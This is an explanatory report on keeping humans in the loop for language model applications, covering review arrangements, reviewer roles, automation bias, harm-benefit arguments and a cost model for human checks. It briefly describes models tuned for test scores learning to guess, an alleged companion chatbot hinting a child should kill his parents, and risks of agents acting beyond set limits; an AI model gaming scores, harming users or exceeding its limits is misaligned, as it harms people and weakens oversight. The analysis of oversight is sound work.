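# Keeping a human in the loop in language model applications: when it is warranted, what it costs and when it works

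## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or correct an automated system's output before it takes effect. Companies, hospitals and governments commonly offer this arrangement as a remedy for AI mistakes. The deployer is the organisation that puts the software to use and decides who checks what, and the reviewer is the person who does the checking. Much of the confusion about whether the remedy works comes from the phrase "human in the loop", which covers several arrangements and even more purposes.

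### Language models and what people build on them

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It adds one, then repeats the calculation. Developers train it on very large collections of text, then train it further to follow instructions. The basic procedure does not look up facts. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of who is accountable for the errors of such systems, explains that a database returns nothing when it has no matching record, whereas a language model returns text either way, and the tone of the text does not show whether anything supports it. A fluent statement without support is usually called a hallucination.

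Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that its training text barely mentions. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so developers who tune models for test scores encourage them to guess. Error rates do fall from one release to the next, but Chaturvedi and colleagues still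 regard hallucination as something to govern rather than leave for later models to fix.

A language model application is any product or work process built on a language model. A chatbot answers people in text. A decision aid gives a professional a draft, score or recommendation, which the professional may use or ignore. An agent acts in other systems by running commands, sending messages or changing records. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the reviewer's work gets harder from risk scores to long text to agents' actions. A risk score is one output to check. Long text often has no single correct version to compare it with, and an agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully read them.

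### Where the phrase comes from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to three sources. In aviation and process control, the human is an operator who works alongside automation and has to prevent harm when it goes wrong. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises force, and the dispute is over whether a person must start each attack, may only abort one, or has no part in it. In machine learning, people label data. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) mentions a learning system that repeatedly sends an annotator the examples it is most uncertain about to label.

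Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, note that "human in the loop" sometimes refers to supervision of a model's training and sometimes to supervision of the finished product. People who use the phrase do not always say which they mean. This report is about supervision of the finished product. Annotators who rate answers during training influence what a model tends to write, but they never see the answer that a particular customer or patient receives. The two kinds of supervision overlap a little, since developers can use the approvals and corrections that people give an agent for further training.

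### Five points at which a person can act

One example is how BJC, a hospital group in St. Louis, and WashU, its university partner, answer patient messages. They receive more than 5 million a year through an online portal. A tool from Epic, a maker of health record software, drafts a reply based on the message and relevant parts of the medical record. A physician or another member of the care team then reviews, edits or discards the draft, and the software never sends anything to a patient directly.

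In the strict sense, "human in the loop" means that a person must approve an output before it takes effect. Baum and Laux call this a gate. Their test is whether the output needs the person's contribution to take effect, not how diligent the person is, so a clinician who signs off every draft unread is still a gate. Deployers know that people can approve drafts without reading them, and some try to watch for it. According to the American Medical Association's *Never terse, always on*, managers at Ochsner Health, a hospital system in Louisiana, measure the time between opening a message and sending the reply. Not all approval is careless, though. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use.

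Suppose instead that each reply goes out after ten minutes unless a nurse who watches the queue stops it. This is called live monitoring, or having a human on the loop. Baum and Laux describe this person as a switch, able to redirect the process but not needed for it to run. If the person monitoring stops paying attention, replies go out unchecked, whereas a system that required a nurse's approval would hold them. The monitor must also be able to see the exchange. Epic's separate chatbot, Ask Emmie, answers patients itself, and TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* reports that neither Epic nor its competitors have a good way to bring clinicians into such conversations without compromising the patient's privacy.

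With escalation, the software answers most patients alone and passes doubtful cases to a person, so the deployer needs a way to measure doubt. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, the model answers the same clinical question ten times and the answers are grouped by meaning. If the groups contain seven, two and one answers, their entropy (a measure of spread, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share) is about 0.80. Full agreement would give 0, and an even three-way split about 1.10. The deployer can instead compare the answer with a set of medical guidelines. If the guidelines support three of its four claims, it scores 0.75, and a deployer who has set the threshold at 0.85 sends it to a clinician. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that the confidence of larger models on multiple-choice questions tracks their accuracy reasonably well, which is some reason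 to trust such signals. But a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times shows no spread, and the comparison with guidelines works only where they cover the question. The clinician is a gate only for the replies that this filter passes on. Nobody checks the others, so the quality of the arrangement depends heavily on the filter.

Checking samples afterwards means that a senior clinician reads, say, fifty of last week's replies, which patients have already received. This is too late to help a patient who has acted on a bad reply, but it can lead the hospital to change the tool's instructions, restrict the subjects it covers or withdraw it. If the hospital instead held all replies until evening and released them only after a clinician had gone through the batch, the clinician could still stop a bad reply before it reached anyone. For that reason, Baum and Laux group such batch review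 with real-time oversight, despite the delay. Samples can also test the reviewers as well as the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing some of the cases in which the person agreed with the machine, to find out whether the person thought before agreeing.

In an appeal, the person affected starts the review. The patient writes back that the answer makes no sense, or asks for a doctor, and a human reviews the case. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) suggest in *Humans in the Loop* that an immediate human review of this kind arguably counts as a human in the loop if it comes before the decision takes effect. For a medical reply, the review usually comes later and only if the patient suspects a mistake, and patients have little reason to suspect one when the text is fluent. TechTarget cites early data that 42% of people who use an AI chatbot do not follow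 up with a doctor. Many of them may have had no need to, but the group also includes people who received a bad answer and believed it.

Sampling and escalation are both forms of selective review, in which a person sees only some outputs, chosen by risk, by uncertainty or at random. Most deployers of any size will want more than one arrangement. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as divided among several people: an operator watches single outputs, an expert takes borderline cases, developers follow the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors how operators and developers communicate. People can also set limits before the tool replies, for instance by barring it from handling messages that mention chest pain. Baum and Laux treat such limits as a separate, anticipatory kind of control, provided someone revisits them in light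 of what the system does.

### What the human is there to do

The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price observe that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely say what they want that person to achieve. They identify nine possible jobs for the human and don't claim that the list is complete.

Most people first think of the human's role as correction, which takes three forms. A reviewer may fix a plain error, counter a bias, or fit a generally sound answer to an unusual case. For example, a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions are available is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Michigan's unemployment agency illustrates the danger of plain errors. It let a system named MIDAS accuse people of fraud without any human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were wrong.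 The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what the reviewers added, but 44% is still a very high error rate for a process that includes human review.

A person can also provide resilience by taking over when the system breaks down, as clinic staff do if the drafting tool fails and messages keep coming. The justificatory job is to give reasons for a decision so that the people it affects can accept or contest it. The dignitary job rests on the view that a person deserves to have another person deal with an important matter, rather than be processed as data. Accountability requires someone who answers for the outcome. That person may be a physician with real authority over the decision, or what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", an employee blamed for harm they had no power to prevent.

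The remaining roles are more mundane. A stand-in shows that the organisation has done something about the risks of automation. A person can also provide friction, slowing a process that would otherwise run too fast. A "warm body" is there to preserve a job. An interface person relays information between the software and the people it serves, as when a doctor turns a patient's vague complaint into terms a program can use.

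A check can do one of these jobs well and fail completely at another, because the jobs demand different things. Crootof and colleagues point out that an error corrector must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision needs insight into how it came about, but no power to alter it. A liability sponge needs only to be present. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports that UC San Diego Health tells patients that software generated part of a message and that a named physician reviewed and edited it. The notice gives the patient a responsible person, and perhaps some sense of having received a doctor's attention. A physician named in such a notice who approved a draft after two seconds would still be accountable for it, but would not have corrected any errors. Conversely, a pharmacist who compared every draft with the patient's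 medication list might stop most dosage errors but do nothing for a patient who wants to know who made the decision and why.

In a harsher example, US safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. A driver can do nothing useful in that second, so having a human in the loop added no resilience, though it did provide someone to blame.

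The purpose also determines whether a human is needed and, if so, who it should be. For a chatbot that handles refunds, Dinstein and Kim would choose experienced service staff with authority to intervene. For a tool that screens résumés, they would choose people with recruiting experience. They would have no human in the loop for a chatbot that helps visitors find a form, since a user who lands on the wrong page can try again.

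### Catches, misses and false alarms

Correction is the easiest job to measure by counting. In an invented example, a clinician reviews 100 drafted replies, 10 of which contain an error that matters.

| | Clinician changes or blocks the draft | Clinician approves the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft contains an error | 6 (catches) | 4 (misses) | 10 |
| Draft is correct | 9 (false alarms) | 81 | 90 |
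| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects or blocks, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. A false alarm occurs when the reviewer rejects or changes a correct output, which happens here with 9 of the 90 correct drafts, or 10%. Review cuts the number of faulty replies from 10 to 4, as long as the six corrections are right and the nine needless changes do no damage. A clinician who approved everything would be right about 90 of the 100 drafts but would catch no errors, so a high share of correct verdicts is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill when errors are rare. Blocking everything would catch all 10 errors but raise 90 false alarms. Crootof and colleagues note that a reviewer who tries to catch more errors will usually also stop more correct outputs.

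Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. A clinician may accept a wrong suggestion by sending a draft with the wrong dose, even though the record on the screen shows the right one. Omissions are harder to notice, because the reviewer has to think of a question missing from a draft unprompted. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, an analysis of AI-drafted replies in primary care, found shortcomings in information gathering, such as absent follow-up questions, in 52 of 139 replies to general messages. A related term, approval fatigue, refers to the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

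Each of these lapses moves a case from the first column of the table to the second, and the deployer may not notice. In ordinary operation a hospital sees only the bottom row, which shows that clinicians changed 15 drafts and approved 85. If they stopped reading, the number of approvals would rise towards 100, and a manager could easily conclude that the model had improved. Somebody has to check independently which drafts were wrong to fill in the rows above, as researchers do when they measure how many errors real reviewers catch.

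## Can the harms of a language model application outweigh its benefits?

A deployer needs a reason to use an application before it needs a way to supervise it. Critics argue that in many settings the reason is too weak. Nobody has published their argument in quite the form below, but its parts recur in the critical literature from 2021 onwards:

1. A language model's errors are fluent, so they are hard to see.
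2. One fault in an application repeats across everyone who uses it.
3. The gains are often small and go to the deployer, while the losses fall on other people.
4. Some of those losses are permanent.
5. In many settings nobody can say in advance which outputs will be wrong.

Therefore, in such settings, a deployer should by default either not use the application or keep it under human control.

The conclusion applies only where most of the premises hold, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that suggests dinner recipes. It also assumes two things that are not on the list, namely that people would not be even worse off without the application and that the person in control stops a good share of the errors. If that person stops hardly any, human control adds cost with little benefit.

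### How the argument developed

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. They pointed to the environmental harm from training, to the prejudices in text collected from the web, and to readers' habit of finding meaning in fluent text that a program has assembled without reference to meaning. They advised developers to weigh the environmental harm and the financial cost before building larger models. The paper appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, when few people outside research had used a language model directly.

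Later that year Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination and leaks of private data to lost jobs. Most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They marked each risk as already observed or only anticipated, and argued that the statistical methods by which models learn language are poorly suited to distinguishing correct statements from incorrect ones. The classification in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, started from this list. But Weidinger and colleagues said they had not weighed benefits against risks, so their list cannot show that the harms are greater.

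They also left out risks that depended on capabilities then several years away, and several years have now passed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how AI programming tools have changed. In 2022, the first widely used assistant completed code as the developer typed. Developers now also use agents that edit code alongside them and agents that work alone on assigned tasks.

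In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that many AI products do not work. From a database of more than 800 incidents compiled by journalism professionals, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. Some products were built for impossible tasks, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others had engineering faults, failed in real use, or did less than their sellers claimed. They argue that one can weigh a product's harms and benefits if it works, but that a product that does not work should not be on the market.

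A collection of failures cannot show how often products fail, and most of these products were not language models. Raji and colleagues also argued that other critics warned about persuasive machine-written disinformation while overlooking the limits of the models. That criticism is less convincing now that language models outscore doctors on some written cases, but their main point has held up better because a product built on a capable model can still fail at its task.

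Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, extended the argument to agents. They rank systems by how much the model decides:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the program runs |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works |
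| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to go on | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing within the program |

Mitchell and colleagues then go through fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and ask what happens to each as the model decides more. Usefulness tends to rise, but so do the risks, most clearly those to privacy, safety and security. At the first four levels, the developers control which code the agent can use, so they can set limits such as blocking it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can open a breach that no developer foresaw. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that people should keep some control even over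 a future system with general human-level intelligence. Supporters of full autonomy reply that such a system could help with problems like hunger and climate change.

The ranking is a judgement based on research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports. The paper does not measure how often harm occurs at each level. Agents have become more useful since it appeared in February 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that, among the first developers to adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in output rose sharply once Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Mitchell and colleagues object only to agents that write and run code beyond limits set in advance, so this finding doesn't contradict their paper. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the coding agents that work alone are designed so that they cannot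 release software directly. A person still reviews their changes, which puts them among the semi-autonomous systems that Mitchell and colleagues regard more favourably.

### Are the errors really so hard to see?

There is decent evidence that people mistake good style for good content. Mitchell and colleagues, in their later paper on oversight, cite studies in which users treated fluency or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Lawyers who filed invented citations in court made much the same mistake.

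It is less clear whether fluency itself does the damage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but identified no study that tested it directly. The review also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestion came with no persuasive prose, yet when it was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and less experienced readers did far worse. The first premise may therefore be right about the danger but partly wrong about its cause, because people also defer to suggestions that aren't eloquent.

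Better models do not necessarily solve this problem. Mitchell and colleagues observed in 2025 that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is usually correct, so users of a better model may miss a larger share of its errors, even though it makes fewer.

The claim that nobody can predict which outputs will be wrong also has support. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), representative tests of general-purpose systems are hard to design, and some faults appear only in real use. The problem is worse with agents. Developers build them to handle tasks that nobody has specified step by step, so nobody can list every way they might fail.

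Still, a deployer can know how many outputs are wrong without knowing which ones. A shop that finds an error in one out of fifty product descriptions can decide whether to accept that error rate, as it does with its staff. Not knowing which outputs are wrong matters much more when a single error can ruin somebody. The fifth premise therefore adds little to the argument without the fourth, that some losses are permanent.

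### Who bears the losses, and can anyone undo them?

Michigan's MIDAS system repeated its mistakes, falsely flagging more than 20,000 cases as benefit fraud. Raji and colleagues describe one of the accused, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. In another of their cases, a tenant-screening tool attached a false arrest record to Davone Jackson, who lost his chance of low-income housing and lived in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter for nearly a year. Neither man had chosen the software. These systems were not language models, but the type of program has little effect on who an error harms.

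A caseworker who misunderstands a rule harms only the people whose cases they handle, but a fault in a language model application can affect people across a whole organisation. If a hospital group used a drafting tool to answer 5 million patient messages a year, a fault in one reply per thousand would send patients 5,000 faulty replies a year if nobody caught it. Such faults can be harder to recognise as a pattern than faults in fixed rules, because a language model may treat similar cases differently. No manager can correct a thousand clerks at once, but developers who recognise a fault in an application can often correct it for every user at once.

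Customer service offers a milder example. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man had booked flights after his grandmother died, and the airline's chatbot had wrongly indicated that he could apply for the bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The chatbot was probably not a modern language model, since the exchange took place in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The case fits the third premise well because the airline had the convenience of automated service while the customer bore the loss until he took legal action. But money could repair that loss, so the case supports refunding customers promptly more than it supports having no chatbot.

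The possible harms of companion chatbots are much more serious. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system designed to seem human can foster dependence and emotional entanglement, and in the worst case self-harm. They cite an NPR report on a lawsuit that accused a chatbot of hinting to a child that he should kill his parents. This is an allegation, and one case doesn't show how common such exchanges are. Still, a product that talks privately with a lonely teenager meets most of the conditions under which harms could outweigh benefits. The user may not recognise bad advice, no colleague or doctor reads the conversation, and nobody can reverse a death. Mitchell and colleagues also note that companionship may benefit some people, though this is still being studied.

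In programming, by contrast, errors are usually easy to undo, because developers store their work as a series of recorded changes, called commits, and can reverse each one. A coding assistant's bad suggestion usually does little harm if someone notices it before release, although faulty software that reaches the public can do lasting damage. Whether an error is reversible depends partly on the process around the model, and a deployer can sometimes make errors reversible, for example by holding a payment for a day before sending it.

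### What have people gained?

Some of the strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial in Pakistan, published in *Nature Health*. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 licensed physicians who worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had been trained to use language models, for 20 hours according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial. The researchers gave half of the physicians access to OpenAI's GPT-4o in addition to their usual resources, while the other half had only the usual resources.

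The registered scoring plan in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for or against them, the final choice and sensible next steps. Physicians with the model scored 71.4% on average, and those without it scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Time per case was nearly the same.

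The effect is very large, but it was measured on written cases, and nobody's health depended on the answers. A rubric that rewards listing evidence for and against each diagnosis may also particularly suit a language model. LUMS concludes that access without training is not enough, but the trial could not test that because both groups received the training.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients who saw 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral. The chatbot, PreA, asked patients about their symptoms and history, suggested possible diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report that the specialist read just before the visit. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or not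 to use it.

Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average with PreA and 4.41 without it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about eleven seconds longer reading the PreA reports than the control group's reports, so they saved more than a minute per patient overall. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. They did not seem to mind, since they rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 in the control group. Specialists rated the value of the PreA reports for coordinating care at 3.69, against 1.73 for the control reports, which contained only age and sex and so were easy to improve on.

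In this trial the gains did not go only to the deployer, which counts against the third premise. But Tao and colleagues measured time and ratings, and did not follow patients to see whether specialists missed fewer illnesses. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings. Results were about the same with and without staff help, which the researchers take as confirmation that PreA can operate autonomously. However, the staff were there to guide patients through the software, not to check its medical reasoning. A specialist saw every patient afterwards, so the trial tested a language model application under human control, as the critics recommend.

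Before the trial, Tao and colleagues also compared PreA with a version they had further trained on recordings of local consultations. In simulated consultations, the further-trained version failed to give a needed diagnosis in 90 of 300 cases and failed to suggest needed tests in 118. It had learned the shortcuts that overworked doctors take. Both versions used the same underlying model, so a hospital cannot tell whether a product works just from knowing that the model it is built on is capable. Raji and colleagues raised this concern in 2022.

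In software, AI tools have increased coding activity much more than the output of finished products. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would be using such tools unrecorded. Together, the three generations of tools raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

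Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and release what the tools produce. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the tools' output and human effort, which means that one replaces the other poorly. For a single stage of work, with equal weights chosen for illustration, output is Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where X is the code produced, H is human work on it and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = −3. If X and H both start at 1, doubling X alone raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only about 26%. The full model links several such stages but limits output in the same way.

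Thirty per cent more releases is still a substantial gain, but it is uncertain because the study was not a randomised experiment and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. They also could not observe most software that companies write for their own use. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomised field experiments on earlier autocomplete tools, with 4,867 developers, and finds that the tools increased completed tasks by 26%. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 points. In another randomised trial, which Demirer and colleagues cite, experienced developers became 19% less productive with agentic tools.

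This evidence partly supports the critics' argument and partly weakens it. A deployer who counts only the extra code will greatly overestimate the benefit. But human review is one of the bottlenecks that limit the benefit, so a deployer who keeps an application under human control has to weigh the lost benefit against the errors that review prevents.

### Compared with what?

Weighing the harms of a language model application against its benefits requires counting people's errors as well as the model's. Physicians in Pakistan who worked without a language model scored below 43%. Michigan's fraud accusations were often wrong even when a human reviewer took part.

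Refusing a tool can do harm, especially to people who have no expert to turn to. Pakistan, for example, has too few medical specialists and heavy patient loads, as LUMS notes. Harm from refusal is also easy to overlook, because a patient whose illness went unrecognised for lack of a chatbot will probably never know, while one who receives a wrong answer from a chatbot may complain or sue.

An application should therefore be compared with what people would otherwise get, which varies a great deal from place to place. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians took a test much like the Pakistani one. They scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians with a model scored similarly in both countries, but those without one scored 74% in the American trial and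 43% in the Pakistani trial. The trials also differed in other ways, including the training the physicians received, so I would not read much into the exact figures. But they suggest that the same kind of tool could be nearly worthless in one hospital and very valuable in another.

The reply about people without experts has a weak point, because the physicians in Pakistan had medical degrees and 20 hours of training with the model, and people with no doctor have neither. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested 1,298 members of the public on ten medical scenarios and found that people who used a language model did markedly worse than the model alone. They presumably left out symptoms, misread answers or ignored good advice. A model's high score on medical cases is therefore poor evidence that it will help a layperson, and the people with the strongest claim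 to such a tool are also those for whom its benefit is hardest to infer from trials with doctors.

Defenders of deployment add that models improve quickly, so the case against them goes out of date. DHInsights reports on a study in which a newer model beat both earlier models and physicians in five experiments with diagnostic and other clinical tasks. GPT-4o, the model used in the Pakistani trial, is already old, and a current model would probably score higher on the same cases. Such progress weakens the claim that gains are small, but it does less to answer concerns about who bears the losses or about human work that the model does not speed up. It can also be a reason to wait, since a deployer who expects a much better model next year gives up only one year of benefits by holding back. Waiting may be the better choice where errors are permanent, though not for the patients who needed help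 this year.

The model in Pakistan, working alone, scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so on that measure adding a physician made the result worse. This is the hardest finding for those who favour human control. But physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, and according to LUMS these involved details of context and red flags (signs that something dangerous may be going on) that the model seems to have missed. An average score that treats every case alike cannot show whether a physician should be involved, because missing a red flag could kill a patient, while a clumsy list of next steps might do no harm.

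So the argument succeeds for some applications and fails for others, and the remaining dispute is over who should have to produce evidence by default. For software that accuses people of fraud, it seems right to demand proof from the agency first, because running the tool alongside the existing process for a year without acting on its output does little harm compared with 20,000 false accusations. In a clinic without specialists, however, a year of delay may also deprive patients of a correct diagnosis, so refusing the tool needs evidence as much as using it does.

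## When is a human check worth its cost?

A deployer who thinks an application might be worth using still has to decide whether someone should check its outputs. Checking takes time and stops only some errors. Whether it is worthwhile depends on seven quantities, shown here with invented values that could be read as dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit of one output | 10 |
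| p | Share of outputs with an error that matters | 0.02 |
| H | Harm from an error that nobody catches | 1,000 |
| c | Catch rate | 0.8 or 0.15 |
| R | Cost of reviewing one output, including delay | 4 |
| f | False alarms as a share of correct outputs | 0.01 |
| L | Cost of one false alarm | 10 |

### Three options

Not using the application is worth 0, and using it without review is worth B − pH per output on average. With review, missed errors still do harm, the reviewer spoils a few correct outputs, and reviewing costs R, so the value is B − p(1 − c)H − (1 − p)fL − R. This assumes that the reviewer repairs the errors they catch. If they can only block those outputs, the deployer also loses B on each one.

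Subtracting the unreviewed value from the reviewed value leaves pcH − (1 − p)fL − R. Review therefore beats no review when

pcH > R + (1 − p)fL,

that is, when the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and false alarms. An application can pass this test and still not be worth using, because the reviewed value may be below zero.

In the example, unreviewed use loses 10 per output, since each output has a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 20. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors cuts the expected harm to 4. Subtracting that harm, 4 for the reviewer's time and 0.1 for false alarms from the benefit leaves a net gain of about 1.9. If the reviewer catches only 15% of errors, the expected harm is 17 and the net loss is about 11.1, worse than with no review. Review beats no review once the catch rate passes about 20%, but the application is worth using only above about 70%.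 Between those rates, review reduces the loss, but the deployer would do better not to use the application at all.

A weak check makes a bad deployment worse, and it may also be the reason the deployment went ahead. A manager who assumes a catch rate of 0.8 expects a small gain from every output. If the true rate is 0.15, the deployment loses 11 per output.

Varying the harm while keeping the other numbers fixed shows where each option is best:

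| Harm of an uncaught error | Best option if c = 0.8 | Best option if c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 256 | Use without review | Use without review |
| About 256 to 500 | Use with review | Use without review |
| 500 to about 1,475 | Use with review | Do not use |
| Above about 1,475 | Do not use | Do not use |

With the weaker reviewer, review is not the best choice at any level of harm. The application should run without review if its errors do little enough harm to tolerate, and should stay switched off otherwise.

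### How long does checking take?

Claims about time saved often leave out the work of finding and fixing errors. R. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use a model to draft a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, accepts it without checking and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to save more time, but somebody will have to deal with the two wrong figures later.

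The most detailed measurements for office work come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which professionals compared language models' work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations with an expert's. The experts needed 404 minutes per task on average, at a cost of $361. Assessing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times faster than the experts. But if an expert reviews each version and redoes the task whenever it falls short, the work goes only 1.12 times faster, or 1.39 times if the expert keeps asking for new attempts. With the older GPT-4o, the experts would have been quicker on their own.

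Newer models succeed more often, so people have to redo less of the work, but they may not spend less time reviewing it. Lijo calculates that 109 minutes of review would limit GPT-5's speed-up to a factor of 3.6 even if every version were perfect. The 109 minutes are only a rough guide, because they come from people grading work, and someone who had to take responsibility for it might take longer.

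Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) report in *Joules-to-GDP* that experts who used AI on the same tasks spent about 23% less time, counting the time for prompting, waiting, review and correction. That is a speed-up of about 1.3, within the range that Patwardhan and colleagues estimated. The assisted work also seems to have been better. GLM 5.2, an open model, matched or beat the assisted work only about half as often as it matched or beat the work of experts without AI, although another language model judged the comparisons.

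Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Professionals rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures, or less than 2% of all its deliverables, as catastrophic. Examples include giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. The decision rule can include the cost of such mistakes. At $86 per review and an assumed catch rate of 0.8, preventing catastrophes would by itself pay for the reviewer if each one cost at least about $6,000. A dangerous diagnosis could easily cost that much, but insulting a customer usually would not.

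Surveys suggest that checking takes up much of the time workers save. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) reports a study by the software company Workday, which found that most users save one to seven hours a week but spend nearly 40% of that on rewriting, fact-checking and correcting. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 digital workers from an institute sponsored by the AI company Glean. They reported saving about 11 hours a week and spending more than six on checking, fixing and rerunning prompts. The U.S. Census Bureau, which has no product to sell, found in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) that about a third of these workers said they had finished tasks one to two hours faster. All of these figures are workers' own estimates. They do not show whether the checking was worthwhile, because workers cannot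 report the harm an error would have done if they had missed it.

### Checking only some of the outputs

Reviewing every output is wasteful if errors cluster. Suppose a filter flags a fifth of the outputs in the example, and that fifth contains 80% of the errors. Out of 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, the reviewer reads 200, which contain 16 errors, and stops about 13 of them at a catch rate of 0.8. The average value is about +2.0 per output, which is slightly better than full review, and the reviewer does a fifth of the work.

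The filter works because 8% of the flagged outputs are wrong, so reading one prevents an expected harm of 64 and costs about 4.1. Only 0.5% of the rest are wrong, so reading one of those prevents an expected harm of 4.0, slightly less than it costs. Selective review and full review have almost the same total value, but selective review saves the deployer wages and lets more errors reach customers or patients, about seven per thousand outputs instead of four.

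Real filters can come close to this. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a small open model on 1,218 prompts, and the model got about 89 wrong. The model's most confident 80% of answers contained 25 errors, which leaves about 64 errors, or 72%, in the least confident fifth. The most confident 35% contained no errors.

Researchers distinguish two ways of building such a filter. In selective prediction, a system withholds an answer when its confidence is too low, and the designer sets the penalty for withholding. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces work on this trade-off back to 1970. In learning to defer, developers train the system to choose between answering and passing the case to a human expert. The expert's ability then matters as well as the model's confidence, because passing on a hard case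 doesn't help if the expert will do worse.

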